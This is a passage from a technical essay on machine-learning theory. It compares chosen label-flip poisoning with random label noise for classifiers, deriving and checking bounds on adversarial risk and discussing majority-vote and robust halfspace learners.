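The calculation does not involve the classifier, so the poisoner needs no access to the model as long as the model will interpolate the training data. He needs to know how inputs are distributed, which distance and radius the test-time adversary will use, and enough about the true labels to supply wrong ones.

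Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, studied the same optimisation problem for a benign purpose, choosing a few examples from an unlabelled collection for people to label. They looked for the examples whose fixed-radius balls together cover the most probability. They proved that this version with balls is also NP-hard, using a construction with as many dimensions as candidate balls. Since the distribution is rarely known, they replaced the probability of each ball with the share of the collection inside it. The task then becomes ordinary maximum coverage, with one set per example, so the greedy method applies.

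A poisoner could do the same with a sample of the data, but he should measure coverage on examples he has not used as centres. In a sparse, high-dimensional sample, each ball may contain only its own centre. A hundred balls would then seem to cover 5% of a sample of 2,000, although a new input would almost never fall in any of them.

Estimating coverage on separate data removes this bias. Suppose the poisoner has 2,000 candidate centres and a budget of 100. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all choices, about 80,000 further examples are enough to estimate the coverage of every choice to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. That is a worst-case figure, and in the heavy-and-light example a few hundred examples would be enough to identify the ten heavy groups.

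### Equal groups

In the equal-groups example, the poisoner can put one wrong label in each of the 100 groups of probability 0.01. This puts every input at risk, so the risk is 1. If 100 labels are flipped at random instead, all of the flips miss a given group with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the expected risk is about 0.63. With 2,000 training examples and a noise rate of 5%, the risk from random flips has a standard deviation of about 0.05 across training sets.

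The in-place poisoner does as well here as one who inserts points, because each group has 20 examples in the sample on average, and it is extremely rare for any group to have none.

Every group counts equally, so random flips do worse than chosen ones only through collisions, when a flip lands in a group that already has one. Collisions alone can never reduce the risk by much more than they do here. If each of N flips lands at random on one of the poisoner's N best centres, they all miss a given centre with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at most 1/e. Each input that the poisoner exposes is therefore still exposed with probability at least 1 − 1/e, so the poisoner's advantage is at most a factor of e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

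The same constant appears in optimisation under uncertainty, where the "correlation gap" compares the best coordinated random choice with an independent one that selects each item with the same probability as the coordinated choice does. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) gives examples in which the gap reaches e/(e − 1) for submodular functions, those with diminishing returns. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026) cites e/(e − 1) as the universal upper limit for submodular functions whose value never falls when an item is added, such as coverage. If a poisoner's advantage exceeds this limit, about 1.58, some of it must therefore come from knowing which points to target.

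### Heavy and light groups

The heavy-and-light example has 10 groups of probability 0.05 and 1,000 groups of probability 0.0005. A poisoner with 10 flips puts one in each heavy group and reaches an adversarial risk of 0.50, while 10 random flips reach about 0.20 on average. Part of the difference comes from collisions. Even if all 10 random flips fell in heavy groups, some would land in the same group, which would reduce the expected risk to about 0.33. The rest of the difference arises because, on average, half of the random flips fall in light groups, where they add almost no risk.

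With 100 flips, nearly all of this advantage disappears. After his first ten flips, the poisoner has only light groups left, so the other 90 add just 0.045, for a total of 0.545. The random corrupter hits almost every heavy group and reaches about 0.52.

| Wrong labels | Equal groups: chosen | Equal groups: random | Heavy and light: chosen | Heavy and light: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
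| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.50 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| 1,000 | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.697 |

The random columns give expected values for exactly the stated number of flips. At a noise rate of 5%, the last row corresponds to a training set of 20,000.

Choosing the points helps a poisoner with a small budget when density is uneven, because a few well-placed flips can hit the best targets before random flips are likely to find them. With one flip and equal groups, choosing gains him nothing. The advantage can also shrink and then grow again as the budget increases. In the heavy-and-light example, it nearly vanishes at 100 flips and returns at 1,000, when the poisoner can put one wrong label in almost every light group, while random flips keep landing in heavy groups or in light groups that already have a wrong label.

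### One group among isolated specks

Now suppose one large group has probability 0.01 and the remaining 0.99 is spread over a vast number of tiny groups, each with negligible probability and more than 2ρ from everything else. One chosen flip exposes the large group, for a risk of 0.01. One random flip lands in the large group with probability 0.01 and otherwise exposes a tiny one, so its expected risk is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times lower.

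For a group of probability p, the ratio is about 1/p, so it grows without bound as p shrinks. But the poisoner's risk is only p, so the absolute difference is at most p. With 100 flips, the random corrupter hits the group of probability 0.01 about 63% of the time, and the ratio falls to roughly 1.6.

The advantage obeys a simple limit whenever the distribution consists of separate groups like these. Let p₁, …, p_N be the probabilities of the groups the poisoner chooses, so that they add up to his best proxy risk V. Random flips expose group i with probability at least 1 − exp(−Np_i), so their expected risk is at least the sum of p_i · (1 − exp(−Np_i)). For a given V, this sum is smallest when the N groups are equal, and therefore

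expected risk from N random flips ≥ V · (1 − exp(−V)).

The poisoner's advantage is thus at most a factor of 1/(1 − exp(−V)), which is about 1.58 for V = 1, 2.5 for V = 0.5 and 100 for V = 0.01. The 100 equal groups, the ten heavy groups and the lone group among specks all come close to their limits. When the groups are separate, the poisoner can do many times more harm than random flips only if the harm he does is small.

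### A hub

The limit fails if one point is close to many inputs that are far from each other. One example is a distribution on a cube in d dimensions whose corners have every coordinate equal to ρ or −ρ. Nearly all the probability is spread evenly over the corners, the remaining small probability ε is at the centre, and all inputs belong to one class. Distance is measured in the max norm, which is the largest difference in any coordinate.

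The centre is exactly ρ from every corner, so at radius ρ one wrong label there exposes every input. Any two corners are 2ρ apart, so a wrong label at a corner exposes only that corner and the centre. A larger radius makes no difference until it reaches 2ρ, when one wrong label anywhere exposes every input.

With d = 40, the cube has about 1.1 trillion corners. If ε is one in a million, 100 random flips include the centre in about one of every 10,000 training sets. In the other training sets, the flips expose about a millionth of the distribution, nearly all of it the centre. The expected risk from random flips is about 0.0001, while the poisoner who inserts points reaches a risk of 1 with a single label.

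If a group of points has diameter at most ρ, flipping the label of any one exposes all the others. The corners are each within ρ of the centre but not of one another, so only a flip at the centre exposes them all. The poisoner gains when a point like this is within ρ of most of the distribution but inputs almost never occur there.

If inputs of different classes lie more than ρ apart, a hub can expose only inputs of its own class. So with two equally common classes, the poisoner would need a separate hub for each to reach a risk of 1.

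Images have a similar geometry at very large radii. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniformly mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, while any two different black-and-white images are 1 apart. But the usual attack radii are far smaller, and no black-and-white image is within 0.1 of the grey one.

### When the poisoner can only flip labels in the sample

An in-place poisoner can use the cube's centre only if it occurs in the training set. With 2,000 examples and ε equal to one in a million, that happens in about 0.2% of training sets. In the other 99.8%, he must flip the labels of corners, and his best choice exposes only about a millionth of the distribution. Averaged over training sets, the adversarial risk he causes is about 0.002, compared with 1 for a poisoner who can insert the centre.

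The poisoner's advantage over random flips is limited on any given sample. Every input he exposes lies within ρ of an example he flips, and the random corrupter flips that example with probability η, so the random corrupter's expected proxy risk is at least η times the poisoner's. Filmus and colleagues note more generally that choosing a share c of the sets at random achieves, on average, at least a share c of the best coverage.

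At a noise rate of 5%, choosing which labels to flip in place can therefore multiply the expected proxy risk by at most 20, however uneven the data. The cube comes very close to this limit. When the centre occurs once in the sample, the poisoner flips its label, and the proxy risk reaches 1, while the random corrupter flips that label 5% of the time.

Both the poisoner and the random corrupter could flip a more common hub more often. If the hub had probability 0.0015, it would appear in about 95% of samples of 2,000, but the random corrupter would also flip it in about 14% of them. The poisoner's average advantage would then be a factor of about seven. To keep the very large advantage of the original cube, a poisoner needs a hub that is rare in the data and the ability to add it himself.

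### Uneven density and hubs in real data

Standard image datasets seem to have few dense regions in pixel space for a poisoner to target. Paleka and Sanyal found that CIFAR-10 images of the same class are not much closer together than images of different classes. At the usual radius of 0.031, the ball around a training image contains no training images of another class and probably very few of its own. If so, a wrong label exposes hardly any inputs beyond the mislabeled image, whichever image that is, and both chosen and random flips have a proxy risk close to zero.

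Yehuda and colleagues found much more usable structure when they measured distance between learned features, the numerical descriptions that a neural network computes from images. With a budget of about one label per class, classifiers trained on examples chosen for coverage were much more accurate than those trained on random examples. In a CIFAR-10 test that added 5,000 labels to an existing 5,000, the same method was the least effective of those compared. This pattern resembles the heavy-and-light example, in which choice matters most while the budget is small. The evidence is indirect, because the labels were correct and the experiments measured accuracy, not adversarial risk.

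When the researchers chose examples by distance between raw pixel values instead, performance dropped significantly. This matters for the poisoner because test-time attacks can usually change an image's pixels only by a limited amount. A region that is dense in feature space helps the poisoner only if its images are also within ρ of each other in the test-time adversary's distance metric.

Hubs do occur in real data, but in a different sense. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studied high-dimensional data in which some points are among the k nearest neighbours of unusually many others. According to *scikit-hubness* (2019), such hubs may spread their class labels too widely, so they would be natural targets for someone poisoning a nearest-neighbour classifier. But a point can be among another's nearest neighbours at any distance, whereas proxy risk depends on a fixed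 radius. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that hubs appear in nearest-neighbour lists but not in fixed-radius neighbourhoods of the same data, so their existence is not evidence that a single flip in a real training set could have the reach of a flip at the cube's centre.

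## How many random flips match the poisoner

At the same radius, flipping one label at a hub can do more harm than thousands of random flips. So no bound on the poisoner's advantage can hold for every distribution unless it gives the random corrupter some compensating advantage. Paleka and Sanyal proved their bound by giving the random corrupter twice the radius and a larger training set.

### The theorem and its proof

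The informal version of their result, Theorem 5, is about adversarial risk itself. The random corrupter's risk at radius 2ρ is at least half the poisoner's at radius ρ, provided that the poisoner's risk stays above some constant and that the random training set has on the order of m log m examples, where m is the size of the poisoned one. The formal version, Theorem 11, compares proxy risks and gives an exact sample size. Let P be the highest proxy risk that a poisoner can reach at radius ρ by inserting N wrong labels. If the random corrupter flips labels at rate η in a training set of

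T = (2N/(ηP)) · (log N + log(1/δ))

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its proxy risk at radius 2ρ is at least P/2. An in-place poisoner cannot exceed P, so the bound covers him too.

The proof starts with the poisoner's best N points, fixed before any training data is drawn. The balls of radius ρ around these points together have probability P. By the sparse-ball lemma used for the covering theorem, dropping every ball with probability below P/(2N) loses at most P/2, so the remaining balls still cover at least P/2.

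A random training example lands in a given remaining ball with probability at least P/(2N), and the corrupter flips its label with probability η wherever it lands. The chance that the ball receives no wrong label from T examples is therefore at most

(1 − ηP/(2N))^T ≤ exp(−TηP/(2N)) = δ/N.

Solving that last equation gives the formula for T. At most N balls remain, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most δ.

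If every remaining ball contains a wrongly labelled example z, then any input x in the same ball is within 2ρ of z, because both lie within ρ of the centre. At radius 2ρ, the random flips therefore expose every input in the remaining balls, which together have probability at least P/2.

The printed proof chooses the poisoner's best set after the random draw. Choosing it before the draw avoids having to account for every possible set at once. The printed theorem also appears to cover all radii with one draw, but the proof handles only one radius at a time. Covering ten radii with the same overall confidence requires replacing δ with δ/10, which adds about 2.3 to the logarithm.

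The same argument works for fractions other than one half. If the threshold for dropping a ball is αP/N, the remaining balls keep a share 1 − α of P, and the required sample size is (N/(αηP)) · log(N/δ). Guaranteeing 90% of P takes five times as much data as guaranteeing 50%.

### The same noise rate, but many more flips

Paleka and Sanyal summarise the result as a comparison between uniform noise and the worst poisoning "with the same noise rate". The rate is indeed the same, but the number of wrong labels is not. The expected number of random flips is

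ηT = (2N/P) · log(N/δ),

so the random corrupter needs (2/P) · log(N/δ) times as many flips as the poisoner, whatever the noise rate.

In the equal-groups example, the poisoner reaches P = 1 with 100 wrong labels among 2,000 examples. With δ = 5%, the formula gives a random training set of about 30,400 examples, with 1,520 flips on average. Both the training set and the number of wrong labels are about 15 times larger than the poisoner's. At a noise rate of 1%, both training sets would be five times larger, but the numbers of flips would stay the same.

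The theorem therefore does not compare two training sets of the same size and noise rate. T is larger than m whenever log(N/δ) exceeds one half, which it does for any useful δ. Raising the noise rate instead of the size is not always possible. For example, 1,520 flips in a training set of 2,000 would be a noise rate of 76%, above the limit of 50%.

The guarantee is also conservative. With 1,520 random flips, the chance of missing even one of the 100 groups is about 1 in 40,000, but the theorem guarantees only half the risk with 95% confidence. A better proof could narrow this gap but not close it.

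### Why a small P costs more flips

The factor 1/P is unavoidable. In the example of one group of probability 0.01 among isolated specks, the poisoner exposes the group with one label, so N = 1 and P = 0.01. Random flips land in the group once in every 100 attempts on average, and it takes 299 flips to hit it with 95% probability. The formula gives 599, about twice as many, because the proof uses a threshold of P/(2N) to drop balls, which is unnecessary when there is only one.

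The same thing happens when the poisoner targets N balls. If the balls have total probability P, a random flip lands in one of them with probability P, so it takes about 1/P random flips to get one flip into the region the poisoner attacks.

This factor does not appear in Theorem 5 because the theorem requires the poisoner's risk to stay above a constant. With N = 100 and P = 0.01, the multiplier is about 1,520 instead of 15, so the random corrupter needs 152,000 flips to guarantee a proxy risk of 0.005.

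### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many cereal boxes a collector must buy to get every coupon in a set when each box contains one coupon at random. The first few coupons come quickly, but most later boxes contain duplicates.

With 100 equal groups, it takes about 69 random flips on average to reach 50 different groups. Reaching the other 50 takes about 450 more, including 100 for the last group alone. The average total is 519, and about 760 flips reach every group with 95% probability. The log N term in the theorem accounts for the wait for the last few groups, and the log(1/δ) term accounts for the extra flips needed to reach them all with high probability. The theorem's figure of 1,520 is twice 760 because the proof allows for balls with half the probability of these groups.

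However, random flips can do half the poisoner's harm without hitting every ball. In this example, 69 random flips give an expected risk of one half.

### Half the risk without the logarithm

A direct calculation gives a bound on the expected risk with no logarithm. Each step is short enough to check, though the bound is not a published theorem about poisoning.

We split the union of the poisoner's best N balls into disjoint cells, where cell k is the part of the kth ball outside all earlier balls. The probabilities a_k of these cells add up to P.

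All n random flips miss cell k with probability (1 − a_k)^n, which is at most e^(−n·a_k). A flip that hits the cell exposes the whole cell at radius 2ρ, because the cell lies inside a ball of radius ρ. The expected total probability of the missed cells is therefore at most the sum of a_k · e^(−n·a_k) over all cells.

The function a · e^(−na) is largest at a = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). There are N cells, so

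expected random proxy risk at 2ρ ≥ P − N/(en).

The bound also holds if the number of flips varies around a mean of n, as it does for the random corrupter.

With equal numbers of flips, n = N, the loss is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. This bound cannot be improved, as shown by the equal-groups example, where the poisoner reaches 1 and 100 random flips reach 0.634. To guarantee half of P in expectation, n must be at least 2N/(eP), or about 0.74N/P, which is fewer flips than the poisoner used when P is above 0.74.

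The table compares the two formulas with the exact number of flips needed for an expected risk of P/2. All the groups are more than 2ρ apart, so doubling the radius makes no difference in these examples.

| Example | Poisoner's N | P | Theorem 11, δ = 5% | 0.74N/P | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 100 | 1 | 1,520 | 74 | 69 |
| Heavy and light groups | 10 | 0.5 | 212 | 15 | 14 |
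| Heavy and light groups | 100 | 0.545 | 2,789 | 135 | 16 |
| One group among specks | 1 | 0.01 | 599 | 74 | 69 |

The third row has the largest gap because 90 of the poisoner's 100 flips add almost no adversarial risk. The calculation works for any subset of the balls he chose, and for the ten heavy ones alone it gives 17 random flips.

For equal numbers of flips, a slightly finer argument gives a stronger bound. The previous bound for separate groups, P · (1 − e^(−P)), came from a sum over groups that is smallest when the groups are equal. Here the same sum is taken over cells, so the bound holds for every distribution if the random corrupter has the doubled radius. At the same training-set size and noise rate, random flips therefore achieve in expectation at least 63% of the poisoner's proxy risk P if P = 1, 39% if P = 0.5 and 10% if P = 0.1.

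The key step, maximising a · e^(−na), also appears in *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011), which addresses a different question. The missing mass is the total probability of the categories that a random sample has not yet included, such as species that an ecologist has not yet seen. Berend and Kontorovich proved that, with N categories and n draws, the expected missing mass is at most N/(en). This bound is nearly tight, because for any n above N, some distribution has an expected missing mass of at least 8(N − 1)/(27n), which is about 80% of the upper bound when N is large.

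They also identified the distributions that leave the most probability unseen. For up to N draws, and slightly beyond, these have N equal categories. The equal-groups example is therefore the hardest case for 100 random flips when 100 separate groups contain all the inputs. With many more draws, the worst case is one heavy category and N − 1 equally light ones. With 100 groups and 1,520 flips, this arrangement would still leave about 2% of the distribution unexposed, while equal groups would leave almost nothing.

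An expected value could in principle hide large swings between training sets. For categories, the swings are small: Berend and Kontorovich cite a result that the missing mass after n draws differs from its mean by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−nε²). Treating the cells as N categories, and everything outside them as one more, gives

random proxy risk at 2ρ ≥ P − (N + 1)/(en) − √(log(2/δ)/n)

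with probability at least 1 − δ, for exactly n flips. In the equal-groups example, where nothing lies outside the cells, 115 flips are enough to guarantee half the risk with 95% confidence. The true requirement is about 80.

This version is weak when P is small, because the square root must also fall below P/2. For the one group among specks, it would require about 150,000 flips, compared with 599 in Theorem 11. The version with the logarithm is therefore better when the poisoner has a few small targets. Sharper bounds on the missing mass may narrow the gap. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives a new upper bound that holds with high probability.

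### Whether the radius has to double

All these bounds except the exact figures use the doubled radius, and for some distributions the doubling is necessary. One example is the cube with a rare input at its centre, where the poisoner reaches P = 1 by flipping a single label. At radius 2ρ, one random flip anywhere also gives P = 1, while the theorem's formula gives six flips.

At radius 1.99ρ, random flips do serious harm only if one of them hits the centre. If the centre has probability one in a million, a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3 million flips. This number grows without limit as the centre gets rarer, even though N and P stay the same. So when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, no formula in N, P and δ can give enough flips for every distribution if the radius is below 2ρ.

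Berend and Kontorovich overlooked this when they extended their bound from categories to spaces with a distance. According to their printed theorem, if N balls of radius ε cover a space, the expected probability of inputs farther than ε from all n sample points is at most N/(en). One ball covers the cube, so the bound after 100 draws would be about 0.004, but the true value is close to 1. Their proof only places an input and a sample point in the same ball, where they can be up to 2ε apart, so the theorem holds for inputs farther than 2ε from all sample points.

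*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives a similar example in Euclidean distance. Inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius 1 in very many dimensions, except for a small probability of being at the centre. Two random points on the sphere lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre, so they are about √2 apart. At any radius between 1 and √2, a random sample covers everything if it includes the centre and almost nothing otherwise. If it includes the centre half the time, the covered share, and so the proxy risk from random flips, has a variance close to ¼, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

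In Euclidean distance, a multiplier slightly above √2 is always enough if the random corrupter gets more flips. Suppose k points lie in a ball of radius ρ, and any two are more than cρ apart. The squared pairwise distances add up to at most k²ρ², so k must be less than c²/(c² − 2), whatever the dimension. For c = 1.8, k is at most 2, and for c = 1.5 it is at most 8.

Let h be the largest k allowed. For a given cell, a random flip is new if it lies in the cell and is more than cρ from every earlier flip there. A cell can have at most h new flips. The chance that the next flip is new never rises, so after n flips it is at most h/(n + 1). Summing over the cells gives an expected random proxy risk at radius cρ of at least P − Nh/(n + 1). At radius 1.8ρ, 4N/P flips are therefore enough for an expected proxy risk of at least P/2, and at 1.5ρ, 16N/P are enough. Maurer uses a closely related count,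 the number of sample points far from all earlier ones, to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed.

Attacks on images usually limit the largest change to any pixel, which is the distance in the cube example. There, extra flips can replace the larger radius only in low dimension. A ball of radius ρ in this distance is a cube of side 2ρ, and halving each side divides it into 2^d smaller cubes, where d is the dimension. Any two points in the same small cube are within ρ of each other. Repeating the calculation with these smaller cells gives

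expected random proxy risk at ρ ≥ P − 2^d · N/(en).

Keeping the original radius thus multiplies the required number of flips by 2 on a line and by 4 in a plane. For the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, the factor is about 10^236.

### What a doubled radius means for images

The factor 2^d is also the ratio between the volumes of the two balls, so in high dimension random flips expose far more inputs at the larger radius. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional region, and each ball of radius ρ holds one billionth of them. A hundred chosen labels expose one input in ten million. A hundred random flips at radius ρ expose almost as many, because their balls rarely overlap. At radius 2ρ, each random flip exposes about a million times as many inputs, and together the hundred flips expose roughly 10% of all inputs.

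The theorem is correct in this case but uninformative. A comparison at equal radius would show that the poisoner gains almost nothing by choosing his points. At unequal radii, the random corrupter appears to do a million times more harm than the poisoner, but the only real difference is the strength of the test-time attack.

Doubling the radius also makes a large difference for trained networks. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training networks to resist attacks, reports that its two best methods correctly classified about 49% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, and between 27% and 29% at 16/255. A defender who cares about changes of up to 0.031 therefore learns little from a guarantee about changes twice as large.

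The proxy also remains a valid lower bound at the larger radius only if different classes lie more than 2ρ apart. The four image sets that Yang and colleagues measured appear to meet this condition, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In SVHN, the tightest case, the smallest distance between classes is about three times the usual radius. In Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from selected ImageNet classes, the distance is 0.180 and the doubled radius is 0.01.

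With classes this far apart, P itself is probably tiny, which is the more serious difficulty. CIFAR-10 images have few close neighbours even within their own class. Suppose a poisoner with 5,000 wrong labels could reach a proxy risk of 0.001. Theorem 11 would then require about 115 million random flips to guarantee 0.0005, but the CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images.

The proxy risk of random flips can be estimated without training a classifier. Maurer analyses a method that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. It takes n random inputs and counts the share that have no other sampled input within the chosen radius. This share estimates the probability that a new input lies outside that radius of all n sampled inputs, with a root-mean-square error of at most √(7/n), or about 0.04 for 5,000 inputs. Comparing the estimates at ρ and 2ρ shows how much of the guaranteed risk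 comes from the larger radius.

### Guaranteed harm and actual harm

Even when P is large and the classes are well separated, Theorem 11 compares only the least adversarial risk that poisoning and random label flips can each force on an interpolating classifier. The informal version refers to adversarial risk and is accurate only in this sense.

A network can have far more adversarial risk than this minimum, as Sanyal and colleagues observe in practice. The poisoner's actual advantage could therefore be larger or smaller than the comparison of proxies suggests. If a network is already vulnerable almost everywhere, carefully choosing which labels to flip can add little risk.

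If the network spreads some errors over wide regions and confines others to single points, a poisoner who knows which errors will spread can choose his labels accordingly. With the T-shaped classifiers, for example, each wrong label on the left half of the line exposes a stretch whose width depends on the learner rather than on the test-time radius ρ, so doubling ρ need not widen it. A poisoner facing such a learner would place his labels so that these stretches cover the line, and Theorem 11 does not limit his gain over random flips.

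## Learners that do not fit every label

All the comparisons so far involve classifiers that reproduce every training label, so one wrong label is enough to put a whole group at risk. Many learners do not reproduce every label. If correct labels can outvote a wrong one, scattered random flips do almost nothing, but a poisoner can still outvote the correct labels in a few places by concentrating flips there.

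### A majority vote

In the equal-groups example, suppose each of the 100 groups has exactly 20 of the 2,000 training examples. The learner finds the more common label in each group and gives it to every point within ρ of that group. The groups lie more than 2ρ apart, so these regions do not overlap. If ties go to the correct label, the classifier errs in a group only when at least 11 of its 20 labels are wrong.

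At a noise rate of 5%, a group has one wrong label on average. The chance of 11 or more is

Σ C(20, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(20−k), summed from k = 11 to 20, ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 5 in 10 billion. This is also the expected adversarial risk from random flips. The in-place poisoner spends his 100 flips 11 to a group, captures nine groups and causes a risk of 0.09. Against an interpolating learner, he reached a risk of 1, and random flips reached about 0.63. The majority vote therefore reduces the poisoner's harm by a factor of 11 and the random corrupter's by a factor of more than a billion.

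Some learners fall between interpolation (t = 1) and the majority vote (t = 11), where t is the smallest number of wrong labels in a group that makes the learner err somewhere in that group. The table shows what happens at different values of t.

| t | Risk from 100 chosen flips | Expected risk from random flips at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.076 | 4.4 |
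| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0026 | 78 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 170 million |

Each step away from interpolation makes the classifier safer against both chosen and random label flips, but widens the gap between them. The first row has 0.64 instead of 0.63 because every group now has exactly 20 examples.

The gap looks smaller when measured in flips. The random corrupter needs a noise rate of about 38%, or 760 flips, to cause an expected risk of 0.09 under the majority vote, while the poisoner needs 100 flips. With more examples per group, the rate the random corrupter needs approaches 50%, ten times the poisoner's.

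More data at the same noise rate helps only against random flips. With 200 examples in each group, the poisoner has 1,000 flips and can still capture nine groups, using 101 flips on each. The chance that random flips capture a given group falls below one in 10⁷⁰.

Inserting new points is a weaker attack here than flipping existing labels, although it is never weaker against an interpolating learner. Suppose the poisoner adds 100 wrongly labelled points to 1,900 clean ones, with 19 clean points in each group. He needs 20 insertions to outnumber the clean points in a group, so he captures five groups, compared with nine by flipping labels.

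A majority vote protects a region only if the region has enough examples. If each heavy group in the heavy-and-light example has exactly 100 examples and each light group has exactly one, a single label decides the vote in a light group. Random flips at 5% therefore change the vote in 5% of the light groups, for an expected risk of 0.025. The poisoner uses 51 flips on one heavy group and 49 on light ones, for a risk of about 0.075. This is only three times the risk from random flips, because the learner still interpolates in the light groups.

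### Why random flips average out

Angluin and Laird proved a general version of the majority-vote result. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is the true one. A rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: when the rule is wrong and the label correct, or when the rule is right and the label flipped. The total probability is

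d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any rule with an error above ε disagrees with at least ε(1 − 2η) more. The learner can therefore pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, provided it has enough examples to detect a gap of that size. For M candidate rules and a failure probability of δ, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that

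m ≥ 2 · log(2M/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. With 1,000 rules, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 2,600 examples at a noise rate of 5% and 212,000 at 45%. At any rate below one half, more data brings the error as close to zero as the learner wants.

Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, but they gave a fast algorithm for one important class of logical formulas. Blanc and colleagues cite later work showing that many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to tolerate random flips at any rate bounded away from one half.

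Efficient algorithms may still need extra data. A halfspace classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates, so its boundary is flat. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) studied halfspaces where every input lies at least γ from the boundary. At a fixed noise rate, about 1/(γ²ε) examples contain enough information to get within ε of the lowest possible error, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their efficient algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²). They also proved that efficient statistical query algorithms, a broad class that uses the data only through averages, cannot avoid the factor 1/ε².

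### Robust learning from randomly flipped labels

A learner can achieve both low test error and low adversarial risk for halfspaces, although the first does not guarantee the second. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, assume that some halfspace classifies every input correctly even after an adversary moves the input by up to γ. Their result covers the usual measures of that distance, including Euclidean distance and the largest change to any coordinate.

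An adversary who moves an input by γ can change the weighted sum by at most γ times the size of the weight vector, measured in a suitable norm. If that size is 1, a halfspace is robustly correct on an input exactly when its margin there exceeds γ. The margin is the absolute value of the sum, counted as positive if the sum's sign matches the label and negative otherwise.

The learner minimises a loss made of two straight lines. For a margin s, the loss is (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s is at most γ, and λ(1 − s/γ) if s is larger, with λ set just above η. Consider an input that the halfspace classifies correctly with a large margin z. If its label is wrong, the loss contains a penalty that grows as (1 − λ)z/γ. If its label is right, the loss contains a reward that grows as λz/γ. Wrong labels occur with probability η and right ones with probability 1 − η, so the part that depends on z averages to

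η(1 − λ)z/γ − (1 − η)λz/γ = (η − λ)z/γ,

which is close to zero. The wrong labels therefore exert almost no net pull on a halfspace that is already right. This cancellation depends on an equal flip rate everywhere, and a poisoner who flips half the labels in one region and none elsewhere destroys it.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm finds, with high probability, a halfspace whose robust error at radius γ/2 is at most η + ε. The radius can be any fixed fraction of γ below 1. They count errors against the noisy labels, but a short calculation converts the result to adversarial risk R against the true labels. An input at risk counts as an error with probability at least 1 − η, and any other input does so with probability η. The robust error is therefore at least η + (1 − 2η)R, which gives

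R ≤ ε/(1 − 2η).

With η = 5% and ε = 1%, the adversarial risk is at most about 1.1%, and it tends to zero as the training set grows. For an interpolating classifier under the same noise, the covering theorem gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk once the training set is large enough.

### The error that chosen flips leave behind

No amount of data removes the effect of chosen flips. Suppose two possible true labeling functions, f₀ and f₁, agree everywhere except in a region A of probability 2η. The poisoner flips the label of each training example in A with probability 1/2, which flips a share η of all labels on average. Each label in A is then equally likely to be either class whether the true function is f₀ or f₁, so both functions produce training sets with the same distribution.

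A learner cannot tell which of the two truths holds, and any label it predicts at a point of A is wrong under one of them. Its expected test errors under the two truths therefore add up to at least 2η, so at least one of these errors is η or more. Adversarial risk is never below test error, so the same bound applies to it.

A poisoner with a fixed budget must use a slightly smaller region, because the number of flips required varies. With 2,000 examples and a budget of 100 flips, a region of probability 0.08 requires 80 flips on average and more than 100 only about 1% of the time. The resulting error is about 4% instead of 5%. The difference disappears in large training sets.

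*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) traces this argument to *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), which introduced "nasty noise". The 1999 paper derived a stronger bound for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. If A is a single input that occurs with probability 2η, the classifier must give it one label, and that label is wrong under one of the truths, so the error is 2η rather than η.

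Blanc proved that a learner whose classifier may randomize its answers can reach a test error within ε of η. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as d/ε⁴, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of possible rules is. When no single input has much probability, the learner can draw the random answers once, in advance, to get a deterministic classifier with about the same test error.

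That conversion can fail for adversarial risk. Suppose A is a single group of diameter at most ρ whose inputs vary continuously, and all of A belongs to one class under f₀ and to the other under f₁. A classifier that gives some points in A one label and some the other puts every input in A within ρ of an error, whichever truth holds. A classifier that gives all of A the same label is wrong throughout A under one of the truths. A deterministic classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 2η under one of the truths, even though no single input is common. To bring the expected risk back down to η, the learner must choose one label for the whole group with a single coin toss. The majority vote's risk of 0.09 is just below this limit of 2η = 0.10.

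The argument requires a learner that allows for both truths. In the equal-groups example, all inputs belong to one class. A learner designed with this knowledge would take a single vote over all 2,000 examples, and 100 flips would not change the result. Prior knowledge about the true rule can therefore remove an error that would remain even with more data.

### Noise between and beyond the two

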